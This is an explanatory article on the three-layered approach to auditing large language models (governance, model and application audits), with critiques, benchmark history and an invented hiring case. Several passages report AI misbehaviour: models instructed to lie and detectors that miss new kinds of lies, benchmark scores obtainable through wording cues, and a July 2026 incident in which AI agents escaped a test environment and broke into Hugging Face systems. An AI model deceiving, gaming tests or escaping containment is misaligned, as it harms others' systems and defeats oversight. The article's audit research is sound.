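# The Three-Layered Approach to Auditing Large Language Models

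## Why the authors wanted a new way to audit language models

The three-layered approach is a 2023 proposal for auditing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains such a model on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage will continue, and the model can then summarise, translate, write code or answer questions. Under the proposal, independent auditors would examine the company that builds the model, the model itself before release, and the products that other firms build on it.

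Mökander, Schuett and colleagues first set out the three-layered approach in *Auditing Large Language Models*, a preprint dated 17 February 2023. The lead author, Jakob Mökander, was finishing a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a co-author. The other two co-authors are Hannah Rose Kirk, a computer scientist at the same institute, and Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Mökander had held a summer fellowship. The journal *AI and Ethics* received the manuscript on the date of the preprint, accepted it on 18 April and published it in May.

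OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months before the preprint appeared, and the chatbot had more than 100 million users within two months. People were already calling for audits. The researchers who coined the term "foundation model" (a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) had asked for rigorous testing and auditing of such models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. But the authors say nobody had yet worked out systematically how to conduct these audits.

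### What an audit is

The authors define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and reporting the result to those concerned. The entity may be an AI system, an organisation, a process or some mix of these. Many researchers use "AI audit" more narrowly, to mean only feeding a system different inputs and studying the outputs, which would rule out auditing a company. The authors base their hopes for auditing on three ideas: regular, transparent procedures contribute to good governance, looking for risks during a system's design can prevent harm, and auditors who are independent of an organisation judge it more objectively.

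The paper grew out of Mökander's work on ethics-based auditing. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), defines this as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with ethics principles, typically ones it has adopted voluntarily. It concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. For the thesis, Mökander spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded the doctorate, as it prepared for and underwent such an audit. The language-model paper is also a chapter of the thesis, where its new title presents it as a piece on ethics-based auditing. In the journal article, Mökander and the co-authors want audits to cover legality and technical robustness as well as ethics.

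### One model, many uses

Earlier AI audits were much easier because the auditor knew what the system was for. If a tool ranked job applicants or read medical scans, the auditor could check it against the rules and known failures of that field. With a language model, one company trains it on text from the internet and many other developers then adapt it, so a hospital's note-taking assistant and a novelist's drafting tool may run on the same model. The company cannot foresee all these uses, and the developers did not choose the training data. The authors write that responsibility for harms was unresolved.

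In the preprint Mökander and colleagues name four properties of language models that defeat existing audits:

- *Generativity.* The model supports so many applications that an auditor can neither judge its purpose nor observe its effects as if there were only one.
- *Emergence.* New abilities appear as developers increase a model's size and training data, so tests before release cannot settle what it will do.
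- *Lack of grounding.* On the authors' account, a model picks up regularities of language and needs no picture of the real world, which makes it hard to audit without seeing the training data.
- *Lack of access.* Companies often let outsiders reach a model only through an interface that takes in text and sends text back, or do not publish it at all. Independent auditors may also lack the computing power for anything deeper.

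For the harms themselves the authors borrow a list from Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), which sorts more than twenty risks into six areas:

1. Discrimination, where a model perpetuates stereotypes and biases.
2. Information hazards, where it leaks private information or infers sensitive facts about people.
3. Misinformation hazards, where it misleads users and wears away trust in shared information.
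4. Malicious use, such as personalised scams and large-scale fraud.
5. Human–computer interaction harms, where people overestimate a system that seems human and use it unsafely.
6. Automation and environmental harms, including the environmental cost of the computing power that models need.

Several of these harms appear only in a particular product, but the authors call the choice between auditing products and auditing models a false dichotomy. Checks can sit at several points in a supply chain, and different risks are best managed at different points. Some can be addressed only by looking at the application. Others, such as those that come from the sourcing of training data, are better addressed upstream, where one correction reaches every product. A company cannot control everything that determines whether its model causes harm, but it remains responsible for proportionate precautions against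 reasonably foreseeable risks at the stages it does control. The authors find the same logic in the AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022.

The reply works, but strictly speaking it supports auditing only the companies, which is the conclusion the authors draw from it. Auditing the model separately needs its own argument, which the authors give in the sixth of their seven claims.

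### The seven claims

The claims came from a literature review. The authors searched five databases for work on auditing AI systems, then followed citations to find procedures that firms, policymakers and industry associations had developed outside academia. They collected 126 documents in all, used them to sort audits into types, and compared what each type can do with what auditing language models requires. They did not test any of the claims on an actual model. The claims rest on earlier research and reasoning from it, and some depend much more on the reasoning than others.

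The first distinction is between compliance audits, which check an entity against fixed standards, and risk audits, which are open-ended searches for what could go wrong. Both have a long history in finance. According to *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, auditors originally verified past transactions against a baseline, and from the 1980s they also began to examine a company's processes to prevent problems. A compliance audit needs a baseline, and in early 2023 language models hardly had one. Sector rules do not fill the gap, because they apply to a particular use and the model is not yet tied to one. Claim 1 is therefore that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance. New standards could make the observation about the missing baseline outdated, but the argument about sector rules would still hold.

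Claim 2 is that external audits are necessary, both to ensure that models are ethical, legal and robust and to hold companies to account. Internal auditors can see everything, but they work for the organisation they are auditing, so there is a risk of collusion, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. Fast-growing capabilities and strong competition, both present in the language model industry, increase the temptation. External auditors are independent but usually see little, so the design of any audit has to include how much access they get. The authors adopt a scale that runs from public information only, through access to the model, to everything the developer has, including training data and internal processes. This is an argument from incentives, backed by research on auditing in general and not by any case of an internal audit of a language model going wrong. It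 gives good reason to distrust internal audits on their own, but leaves open whether external ones would do better.

The third claim, that feasible and effective audits require active collaboration between the company and the auditor, has the most debatable support. The alternative is the adversarial audit, in which outsiders probe a system without privileged access to expose harm. It descends from field experiments in social science. In one that Mökander describes, researchers sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. The authors support their preference for collaboration by citing Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about auditing in general, written long before large language models existed. Mökander takes from Power that audits work best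 when both parties pursue a common goal, but also that the primary function of financial audits is to produce comfort, which is an awkward fit if the auditor's job is to find faults.

The preprint itself describes an audit that worked without the vendors' collaboration. Researchers tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found them less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved their systems after the findings were published. Those systems were narrow, and the authors have a better argument for collaboration on language models, because evaluating one takes resources and expertise that the company is best placed to provide. This suggests that deep audits need collaboration in practice, but it does not show that adversarial audits are ineffective.

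Claim 4 is that auditors must look at both organisations and technology. A governance audit covers a company's development processes, incentives and division of responsibilities, while a technology audit covers the properties of the system. This again follows from the supply-chain argument, since querying a finished product cannot correct careless sourcing of data. Claim 5 is that technology audits will need significant changes in method, whereas existing practice in governance audits seems to carry over. The technology audits in the literature review had mostly dealt with systems that have one function in a well-defined setting, such as improving image analysis in radiology or detecting corporate fraud. This suggests that the same methods will miss much in a system with no fixed setting.

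Claim 6 justifies auditing the model separately. There are three types of technology audit. Functionality audits examine what a system is for, model audits examine how it was built and how it performs on tests, and impact audits examine its effects on people and the environment. A company about to release a language model knows little about its future uses, so it cannot say much about purpose or impact, but an auditor can still examine the model. The claim is therefore that model audits will play a key role in identifying limitations and communicating them to downstream developers, who can then avoid some of the harm. This is an argument by elimination, and its prediction depends on whether tests of a model in isolation provide useful information about the products that developers later build on it.

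Claim 7 concerns the timing of audits. Auditors can examine a system before or after deployment, and after deployment they can take snapshots or monitor it continuously. Most existing procedures were snapshots. The authors hold that audits of language models must include continuous monitoring after deployment, because models display emergent capabilities and some keep learning from new data. These reasons are weaker than they look. Emergence, as the preprint uses the term, comes from scaling a model up, which a developer does before release, and the authors grant in a footnote that a model, once fixed, does not update itself on what users type. They give a stronger reason elsewhere, which applies even to a model that never changes: nobody can anticipate every risk that arises as a system interacts with a complex environment over time.

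### From six claims to seven, and from claims to a blueprint

The February preprint has only six claims because it lacks the one about collaboration. It does include a remark that governance audits are most effective when auditors and companies work together. For the journal version, the authors turned this remark into a general claim, added the contrast with adversarial audits to support it, and made collaboration a condition of all three layers. They also extended the claim about external audits to include holding companies accountable. The list of four troublesome properties lost its own section, and the authors replaced that section with material reflecting how much had happened that spring: ChatGPT's user numbers, OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, a section on the calls for audits, and a fuller answer to the worry that values such as privacy and personalisation conflict, so that no audit can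 certify a model as ethical in any universal sense.

The authors looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy all of their claims. Together, the audits had to be sufficient to identify the risks, feasible in practice, and worth their cost. Overlapping audits make responsibilities unclear and use up scarce resources, although the authors acknowledge that some redundancy is valuable in safety engineering. They put no figures on the costs or benefits, so weighing them is a matter of judgement. The result also depends on the claims being right. An auditor who rejected the claim about continuous monitoring, for instance, could arrive at a smaller set.

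According to the preprint's appendix, Mökander and colleagues' last step was to discuss the draft in over 20 semi-structured interviews with researchers, professional auditors, developers at leading AI companies and policymakers in different jurisdictions, and the final blueprint is the result of those consultations. They do not say what the interviewees objected to or what changed in response, so readers cannot tell how rigorously the interviews tested the draft. In the thesis, Mökander instead describes refining the draft by comparing it with existing frameworks for managing risk and governing IT and by including improvements from the co-authors, and does not mention interviews in that account.

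The result was a set of three audits that draw on older practices: auditing software companies' procedures, testing and verifying computational models, and certifying consumer goods before they go on sale.

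## How the governance, model and application audits work together

Governance and model audits start before anyone builds a product on the model, while an application audit continues for as long as people use the product. Auditors need different evidence for each type of audit, so they get different amounts of access and write for different readers.

### Governance audits

Some decisions that affect how dangerous a model is, such as who may use it, are hard to see in the finished model. An auditor therefore has to examine the technology provider, the company that trains and releases the model. Mökander and colleagues set three tasks for this governance audit and call them "merely a minimum baseline".

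One task is to review whether the provider's development process and quality management can catch the risks of language models. The provider has its own quality experts, but confirmation bias may keep them from noticing serious flaws. Under the three-layered approach, the auditor should keep accountability separate from blame at this stage, presumably because staff who expect blame have a reason to hide problems.

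The auditor also creates an audit trail, a chronological record of what the model is for, which design choices the provider made, and how it trained and tested the model. Much of this can come from documents that developers already write, such as datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and how people labelled it, and model cards, which summarise a model's intended uses and test results. "Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" cites Meta's detailed notes on its OPT model as an example of good documentation. The provider can write the intended uses into the licence that downstream developers sign, and recorded specifications make it easier to check whether a system complies with the law. The paper also predicts that staff who must justify a choice in writing will think harder about its drawbacks.

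The remaining task is to map who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for a failure. "Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" gives the example of gender-classification systems that worked badly for darker-skinned women. Because the vendors improved them so quickly after the findings came out, the paper concludes that the cause must have been poor risk management and nothing inherent in the technology.

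All this requires the highest level of access: documents, staff, premises, training data and training procedures. IT auditors already get this kind of access, although the parties first need non-disclosure and data-sharing agreements. *Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach* considers it especially important for safety, because providers may have high-risk projects they prefer not to discuss publicly, and an outsider should check the safeguards around them.

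The auditor gives a full report on the weaknesses to the provider's managers and directors, who decide what to do about them. The report usually stays private, but the auditor can share selected evidence from it with regulators and downstream developers. *Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach* also argues that governance audits improve accountability because publishing the results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes. Private reports fit poorly with this argument, because the gain in accountability then depends on how much the selected evidence reveals.

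Governance audits deal most directly with two of the six risk areas, malicious use and information hazards. The auditor can check the licence terms and access controls, and review how the provider collected its data and whether it used privacy techniques in training. Governance audits affect the other four areas mostly indirectly, by improving information about what the model is for and where it fails.

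### Model audits

The model auditor examines the model after its initial training and before its release, so that the provider learns what it does badly in time to retrain it and downstream developers find out before they build on it.

Model audits are difficult because a language model has no fixed purpose. The auditor can examine properties that do not depend on any use, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent, but this requires substantial resources for very large datasets. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses and combine the results in a weighted score. The authors consider the second approach more promising for measuring performance. However, someone still has to guess how people will use the model to decide how much summarising a medical record should count relative to writing a poem.

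The authors recommend testing characteristics that meet three criteria:

- *Socially and ethically relevant.* The characteristic has a direct link to one of the known risks.
- *Predictably transferable.* It affects the products that developers will build on the model.
- *Meaningfully measurable.* Auditors can assess it with the tools they have.

Because of the last criterion, the authors leave most of the subject of unjust discrimination to application audits. An auditor can find bias in the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the country. The link between biased data and a biased model is also complicated. According to a footnote in the manuscript, biased data can sometimes help a model recognise bias and, with human feedback, avoid it.

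Four characteristics serve as examples:

- *Performance* is how well the model does on a range of tasks. Auditors can use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to compare it with people. GLUE, for instance, combines several language tasks into one score. Models quickly caught up with non-expert humans on such tests, which left little room to tell good models apart, so the authors recommend using many benchmarks, including harder ones.
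- *Robustness* is how well the model handles unexpected input, including deliberate attacks. One version, group robustness, compares how well it works for different groups of people.
- *Information security* is how difficult it is to extract training data from the model. Researchers have recovered names and social security numbers this way. A metric called exposure estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences in its training data. Training methods that protect privacy reduce memorisation, but they generally make the model less accurate and slower to train.
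- *Truthfulness* is, on the authors' definition, how far the model can distinguish the real world from possible worlds. In practice they suggest measuring how often it produces falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are.

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extend the approach to systems that also produce images and other media. They keep the first three characteristics but drop truthfulness, and they stress that the list is only illustrative.

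A model audit requires what the paper calls medium-level access. Auditors can do whatever the developer can do with the model, including changing its parameters, but they do not see the company's internal processes. They also need the training data, for example to measure exposure. The paper's scale places training data at the highest access level, so a model audit needs somewhat more access than the label suggests.

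The auditor's report on capabilities and limitations goes to the provider, which can use it to retrain the model and set the terms of its licences. Downstream developers get the findings through documents such as model cards. The model audit most directly addresses information hazards and misinformation hazards.

### TruthfulQA, in 2021 and now

The only truthfulness test the 2023 article names is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The questions test for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in the text it learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

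TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would get wrong. Of these, 437 remained from a larger set after the removal of those GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, and the other 380 were not tested on it beforehand. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "No comment" every time, so TruthfulQA also scored informativeness. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful, which suggested that making models bigger would not solve the problem.

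That pattern has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, reported that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, and that the best one tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. The post also introduced a replacement for the multiple-choice version of the test. In the old version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The new version offers one right answer and one wrong one. Most models did better on the new version, which is some evidence that they had not been using that trick.

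The new version has a similar flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. It sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The main clue was negation, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The researchers removed the question pairs with the strongest wording clues, which left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen openly available models rank in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one. So a model could get a good score from style alone, but the result does not show that existing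 models did.

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives two more reasons to be careful with a high score: public questions inevitably end up in training data, and a model can avoid common myths and still invent facts in longer answers. Mökander and colleagues had already warned that a good result does not mean a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

Newer tests focus on different failures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the 6,000-question test in *AA-Omniscience* to be harder and to avoid rewarding guessing. It penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance, on a scale from −100 to 100. The best model in their paper scored 4.8. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs it. The model report *Thomson* (2026) tests memory and faithfulness separately. One benchmark has 1,000 short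 factual questions that the model must answer without sources, and another has 860 items that check whether long answers stick to the documents supplied.

An auditor today could still use TruthfulQA, preferably the cleaned version, to check for popular misconceptions. A low score would be a warning, but a high score doesn't give much assurance, because high scores are now common and easy to get for the wrong reasons.

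### Application audits

Many harms depend on who uses a product and for what. The same expression may be acceptable in one setting and offensive in another, and training a model to avoid toxic language can suppress writing by or about marginalised groups. These problems are easier to judge for a particular product, so the three-layered approach includes an application audit, which has two parts.

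In a functionality audit, the auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical. If it isn't, testing how well the product works is pointless, and the authors would keep it off the market. The auditor then checks whether the purpose fits the provider's intended uses for the model. The auditor also checks whether the developer has allowed for the model's known limitations and whether the developer is overstating what the product can do.

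In an impact audit, the auditor examines only the product's effects, not its purpose or design. Before launch, the auditor can test the product in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of the real setting, or work through plausible scenarios. Auditing continues after launch because real settings often differ from test settings. Someone can review samples of the outputs periodically, or a program can monitor them continuously and raise an alarm or intervene when they exceed set limits. Interviews with users can uncover problems that counting outputs would miss. If the impact is unacceptable, the developer must redesign or withdraw the product.

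Most of an application audit requires only low access. The auditor can send inputs to the product and study its outputs, and can often judge legality from user instructions and the companies' public claims. Some checks also require the product's input data. In return for this limited access, "Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" calls for the results to be made public, at least in summary, and suggests registries where regulators and customers could find them. It does not treat a completed audit as a certificate, which would require fixed standards and an institution to protect the integrity of the process.

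"Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" relies mainly on application audits to address discrimination and the harms that arise when people trust a human-seeming system too much. These audits can also catch some information hazards that a model audit cannot, such as a product correctly inferring something sensitive about a user. In the sixth risk area, an impact audit can cover environmental effects, but according to the paper, audits are not expected to deal with the loss of jobs to automation.

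### How results pass from one audit to another

A functionality auditor can check a product against the model's intended uses only if the governance audit has made the provider define them. Likewise, the auditor can tell whether a developer has ignored the model's weaknesses only if the model audit has put them on record. In the 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues state this dependence explicitly and list what the audits exchange. The main exchanges are these:

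| From | To | What passes on | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Model audit | Training datasets and access to the model | The model auditor runs the tests |
| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses | The functionality auditor checks the product's purpose |
| Model audit | Governance audit | The model's characteristics and limitations | The provider sets licence terms and plans retraining |
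| Model audit | Application audit | The model's limitations | The functionality auditor checks that the developer allowed for them |
| Application audit | Model audit | Logs of the product's outputs | The provider redesigns the model and revises the model card |
| Application audit | Governance audit | Impact reports | The governance auditor checks that the provider has a way to act on them |

*Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach* would require governance and model audits for every provider but use application audits "more selectively", without giving a rule for choosing the products. This is probably for practical reasons, since there are few providers and a great many products. But only application audits provide evidence about real effects and the continuous monitoring that the paper treats as essential, so a provider would get neither for a product that wasn't chosen.

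### An invented example: a hiring assistant

The following case and its figures are invented. A provider trains a language model, and a small software firm uses it to build a hiring assistant that reads written applications and draws up a shortlist.

In the governance audit, the provider records that developers may use the model in hiring only if they test for differences between groups of applicants. The audit trail shows that the training data contain little writing by non-native speakers of English. The map of responsibilities lists a manager who must handle reports of harm. The model auditor then tests group robustness and reports that the model is weak on non-native English, and the provider adds this to the model card.

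The software firm reads the card and instructs the assistant to ignore grammar and spelling mistakes. The functionality auditor finds that the product is legal and meets the provider's conditions, and accepts the instruction as a sensible precaution, although nobody yet knows whether the instruction works.

After launch, the impact auditor obtains the records of 200 applicants, half of them native speakers. The assistant shortlisted 30 of the 100 native speakers and 18 of the 100 non-native speakers, so its rate for non-native speakers was 60% of its rate for native speakers. If it had shortlisted both groups at the higher rate, the shortlist would have included 12 more non-native speakers.

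The ratio does not prove that language caused the gap. If the assistant treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, and the native speakers may have been better qualified. But the auditor knows from the model card to check the effect of language. An editor rewrites the rejected applications in native-sounding English without changing their content, and the auditor runs them through the assistant again. Many now make the shortlist, which suggests that language was the cause.

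The firm sends the logs to the provider, where the responsible manager passes them to the engineers, who find that the model leaves work experience out of its summaries when an applicant describes it in an unusual way. They retrain the model on more non-native writing, the model auditor repeats the test, and the provider revises the card. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks how long this took and whether the provider warned its other customers. An unaudited legal-advice service that runs on the same model also gets the improvement when it switches to the new version.

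Without the governance audit, the company receiving the logs might not require anyone to read them. The functionality auditor would have no conditions on hiring to check the product against, and the engineers might have no record of the training data to help explain the weakness.

If the model audit alone were missing, the impact auditor would still find the ratio of 0.6. But the firm would have had no warning beforehand, and the auditor would have to look for the cause with little more than the product's inputs and outputs.

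Without the application audit, the provider and the firm would know that the model was weak on non-native English, but not that people were losing interviews because of it. The instruction to ignore grammar would look like a solution. This could easily happen, because the three-layered approach would not require an application audit for every product.

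## What the three audits can miss

An auditor can follow every step of the three-layered approach and still reach the wrong answer if a test measures the wrong thing. Mökander and colleagues say this limits any attempt to audit language models. They also accept that some harms need political remedies, which auditors cannot supply.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. It matters most in model audits, where the auditor has to assign numbers to qualities such as robustness and truthfulness.

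The authors' main example is truthfulness. They argue that a language model can work without a picture of the real world, so nothing inclines it to describe that world over any other that is internally coherent. Philosophers disagree about how far this is a fault. Realists believe there is one truth, at least about the natural world, while relativists think truth depends on conventions and on how people assess claims. The authors leave the question open. They note that courts decide what is true every day without philosophical agreement, and they want auditors to choose a workable definition of truth too and judge it by how useful it is in practice.

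A workable definition of fairness can still be a poor one, because real judgements about fairness depend heavily on context that a single score leaves out. Demographic parity requires a system to approve the same share of people from each group, while counterfactual fairness requires that nobody's result would change if that person had belonged to another group. The authors describe such definitions as mutually exclusive, so an auditor has to make an ethical choice between them. Companies may also start to train for the score once it matters to them, and a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

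In the 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues ask what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would even mean. They also call for new tests that resist manipulation, a slight change from the 2023 paper, which called for tests with high construct validity.

Mökander and colleagues do not explain why the chapter leaves out truthfulness. Misinformation is still one of the chapter's six risk areas, and they still think model and application audits address it better than governance audits do, but none of the three remaining characteristics measures it directly.

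Recent work on lie detection shows that a good score can be badly misleading. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to recognise when a language model was lying. They used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

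The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and the most access to the model, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure to avoid harm picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on these lies. Detectors trained on more data often did worse on new kinds of lies.

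Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie. An auditor who tested them only on the first kind of lie would have reported that they were nearly perfect. The four models are well behind today's best, so the figures might differ for newer models, but an auditor would still need to test a detector on lies it was not trained on.

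Governance audits have a similar weakness because they depend on records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research on the obstacles to auditing and finds that people in the industry often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, since developers work on several projects at once. Poor records can hide irregularities in how a company processed its data. An auditor can usefully report that documents are missing, but may be unable to reconstruct what happened without them.

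### Harms that need political remedies

Job loss is the 2023 paper's example of a harm that auditing cannot fix. Language models may take work away from translators and copywriters, but Mökander and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a failure of the technology. They think building less capable models would be counterproductive because society would lose the benefits. They worry instead about how fast the change comes and who gets the gains, and they leave both to social and political reform.

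"Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" gives two more reasons why audits cannot eliminate risk. Most risks never fall to zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness, so a responsible company has to guard against all of them.

These concessions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with an earlier claim in the same paper that the three audits are "jointly sufficient to identify LLM-related risks". The appendix goes further and refers to "the full range of risks". Yet the limitations section says the blueprint does not capture every risk on the list by Weidinger and colleagues, which was the paper's starting point.

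The statements may be compatible for some harms, if auditors identify the risks and parliaments deal with them. But it is hard to see which of the auditors would spot the job losses, because an impact auditor examines one product at a time. Suppose 500 firms each release a translation tool, and each tool puts two translators out of work. Every auditor might reasonably report a negligible effect, and nobody would add up the thousand lost jobs.

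Even a single product's social effects can be very hard to establish. In the 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues give the example of Facebook, where researchers have struggled to determine whether the recommendation algorithm causes polarisation.

The two statements are therefore inconsistent, and the claim of sufficiency should be dropped. The audits are designed to find risks that show up in a company's procedures, a model's test results or the effects of a particular product, which covers many risks but not all of them. The 2024 chapter does not repeat the words "jointly sufficient", and its authors call the risks they discuss "illustrative, not exhaustive".

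No one tested the claim either. The 2023 paper reports no trial audit of a provider, a model or a product using the scheme. It describes designing audit procedures as "an art, not a science" and says there is no guarantee of finding the best course of action. A trial on even one model and one product, for instance with faults planted in advance for the auditors to find, would have given some idea of what the audits overlook.

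### Procedures that go out of date

The 2024 chapter adds that any fixed procedure risks becoming obsolete as the technology changes, a limit the 2023 paper did not list separately. AI systems differ in how autonomous, complex and adaptable they are, so a procedure that suits one may miss the problems of another. If a system acts largely on its own in changing surroundings, it is hard to predict how it will fail, and therefore hard to specify in advance what an auditor should check. The authors omit this limit when they list the main ones again in their conclusion, but they do say there that the approach will need continual revision.

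In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The harm came from the test itself, not from a product that another firm had built. The three-layered approach puts its continuous monitoring in the application audit, but there was no application to monitor. A model audit might not have helped either, since it consists largely of tests and would need safe conditions of its own. The governance audit would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in, because the auditor is supposed to examine the safeguards around high-risk projects.

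Mökander and colleagues foresaw other ways their procedure could become outdated. Developers continually retrain open models and upload new versions, so it is unclear which version to audit and when. If companies personalise their models, each may have many slightly different versions, making model audits harder to standardise. Governance audits also make most sense while only a few organisations can train a language model. If training becomes cheap enough for thousands of organisations, auditing every provider will look much less practical.

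### Harm that arises between the layers

A product built on a language model usually has many other parts, which may include standing instructions, safety filters, a database and services from other firms. Each part can change what the next one does. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade and argue that model audits and application audits both miss much of it. They criticize current auditing practice in general.

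One illustration of the problem is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up the employee's recent messages and finds mentions of project deadlines and late-night work. An AI service classifies this as a mental-health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. A formal report is now on file, although the employee had expressed only a moment of stress.

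Under the three-layered approach, the governance auditor might find that the language model's provider has excellent procedures. The model auditor might also find nothing wrong, since the model replied suitably to the plan it received. The crisis classifier may come from a different firm, and if it isn't a language model, the approach doesn't require an audit of its maker.

The application audit could still catch the problem, if someone chose this chatbot for one. An impact auditor who compared the formal reports with the original messages would probably notice that ordinary stress was being treated as a crisis. But an auditor who could see only inputs and outputs would struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the database, the classifier or the crisis plan, so the company wouldn't know whom to ask to fix it.

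Neumann and Singh make a similar point about audits in general. Testing a model on its own leaves out the rest of the product, but auditors who test the finished product may see that something happened without seeing why. Tests may also miss some effects because certain components switch on only under particular conditions. AI agents make this worse because they can choose different tools on each run. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) helps only partly, because the software around the model can remain hidden.

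The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It makes a good case that such failures are possible and hard to trace, but does not show how common they are.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) begin *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Among the main causes they name are control software that went into service without adequate review and pilots who had not been trained to counter its errors. Aviation has had audits of how parts and people work together since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon call these "system integration audits" and ask whether AI has an equivalent.

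One review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat integration as a central part of an AI audit. Of these, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one. Fewer than 30% deal with general-purpose or generative systems, and those that do tend to assess the model's risks and the product's risks separately. Providers and the firms that build on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. The searches date from November 2024, so the review gives little idea of what auditors have tried since. Still, it suggests that Neumann and Singh are right about the gap and that there was little tested practice to fill it.

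The 2024 chapter is one of the 58 documents, and Davis and colleagues treat it as an example of broad coverage. They distinguish three kinds of integration: among the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between separate AI systems. On their reading, the model audit deals with the first, the application audit with the second and the governance audit with the third. This counts in favour of the three-layered approach, but the chapter is only a proposal. It assigns someone to examine each kind of integration but doesn't show that they would find anything.

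An audit that Mökander observed at AstraZeneca gives some reason for doubt. Outside partners supplied training data and models, and according to Davis and colleagues, relying on them limited what both the company and the auditors could examine.

A defender of the three-layered approach could reply that its audits exchange results, so a product's output logs reach people who can change the model. But these results are mostly findings about one company, one model or one product. The audits also overlap, and training data, for example, may come up in both the governance audit and the model audit. However, the provider controls that data, whereas the chatbot went wrong among components that may come from several firms.

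Mökander and colleagues considered a further layer, governance audits of downstream developers, which would come closer to solving the problem. An auditor of the chatbot's developer could ask for a list of its components and find out whether anyone had tried the crisis classifier on ordinary complaints about work. They rejected this layer because so many scattered developers build on language models that the audits would be difficult to carry out. That difficulty is a good reason not to audit every developer, but it is a weaker reason to audit none, since they already restrict application audits to selected products and could restrict this layer in the same way.

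### Whether auditors would see enough

Mökander and colleagues would give auditors the most access in governance audits and the least in application audits. The study by Goyal and colleagues, which cites the 2023 paper only in passing, suggests that the right amount of access depends more on the auditor's question than on the layer.

Besides lie detection, they simulated two audits of small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. For each audit, they trained neural networks to act as the auditor and varied the number of queries it could make, its computing capacity and its access to the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the classifier's answers. Higher levels added the raw score behind each answer and then the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results of the calculation.

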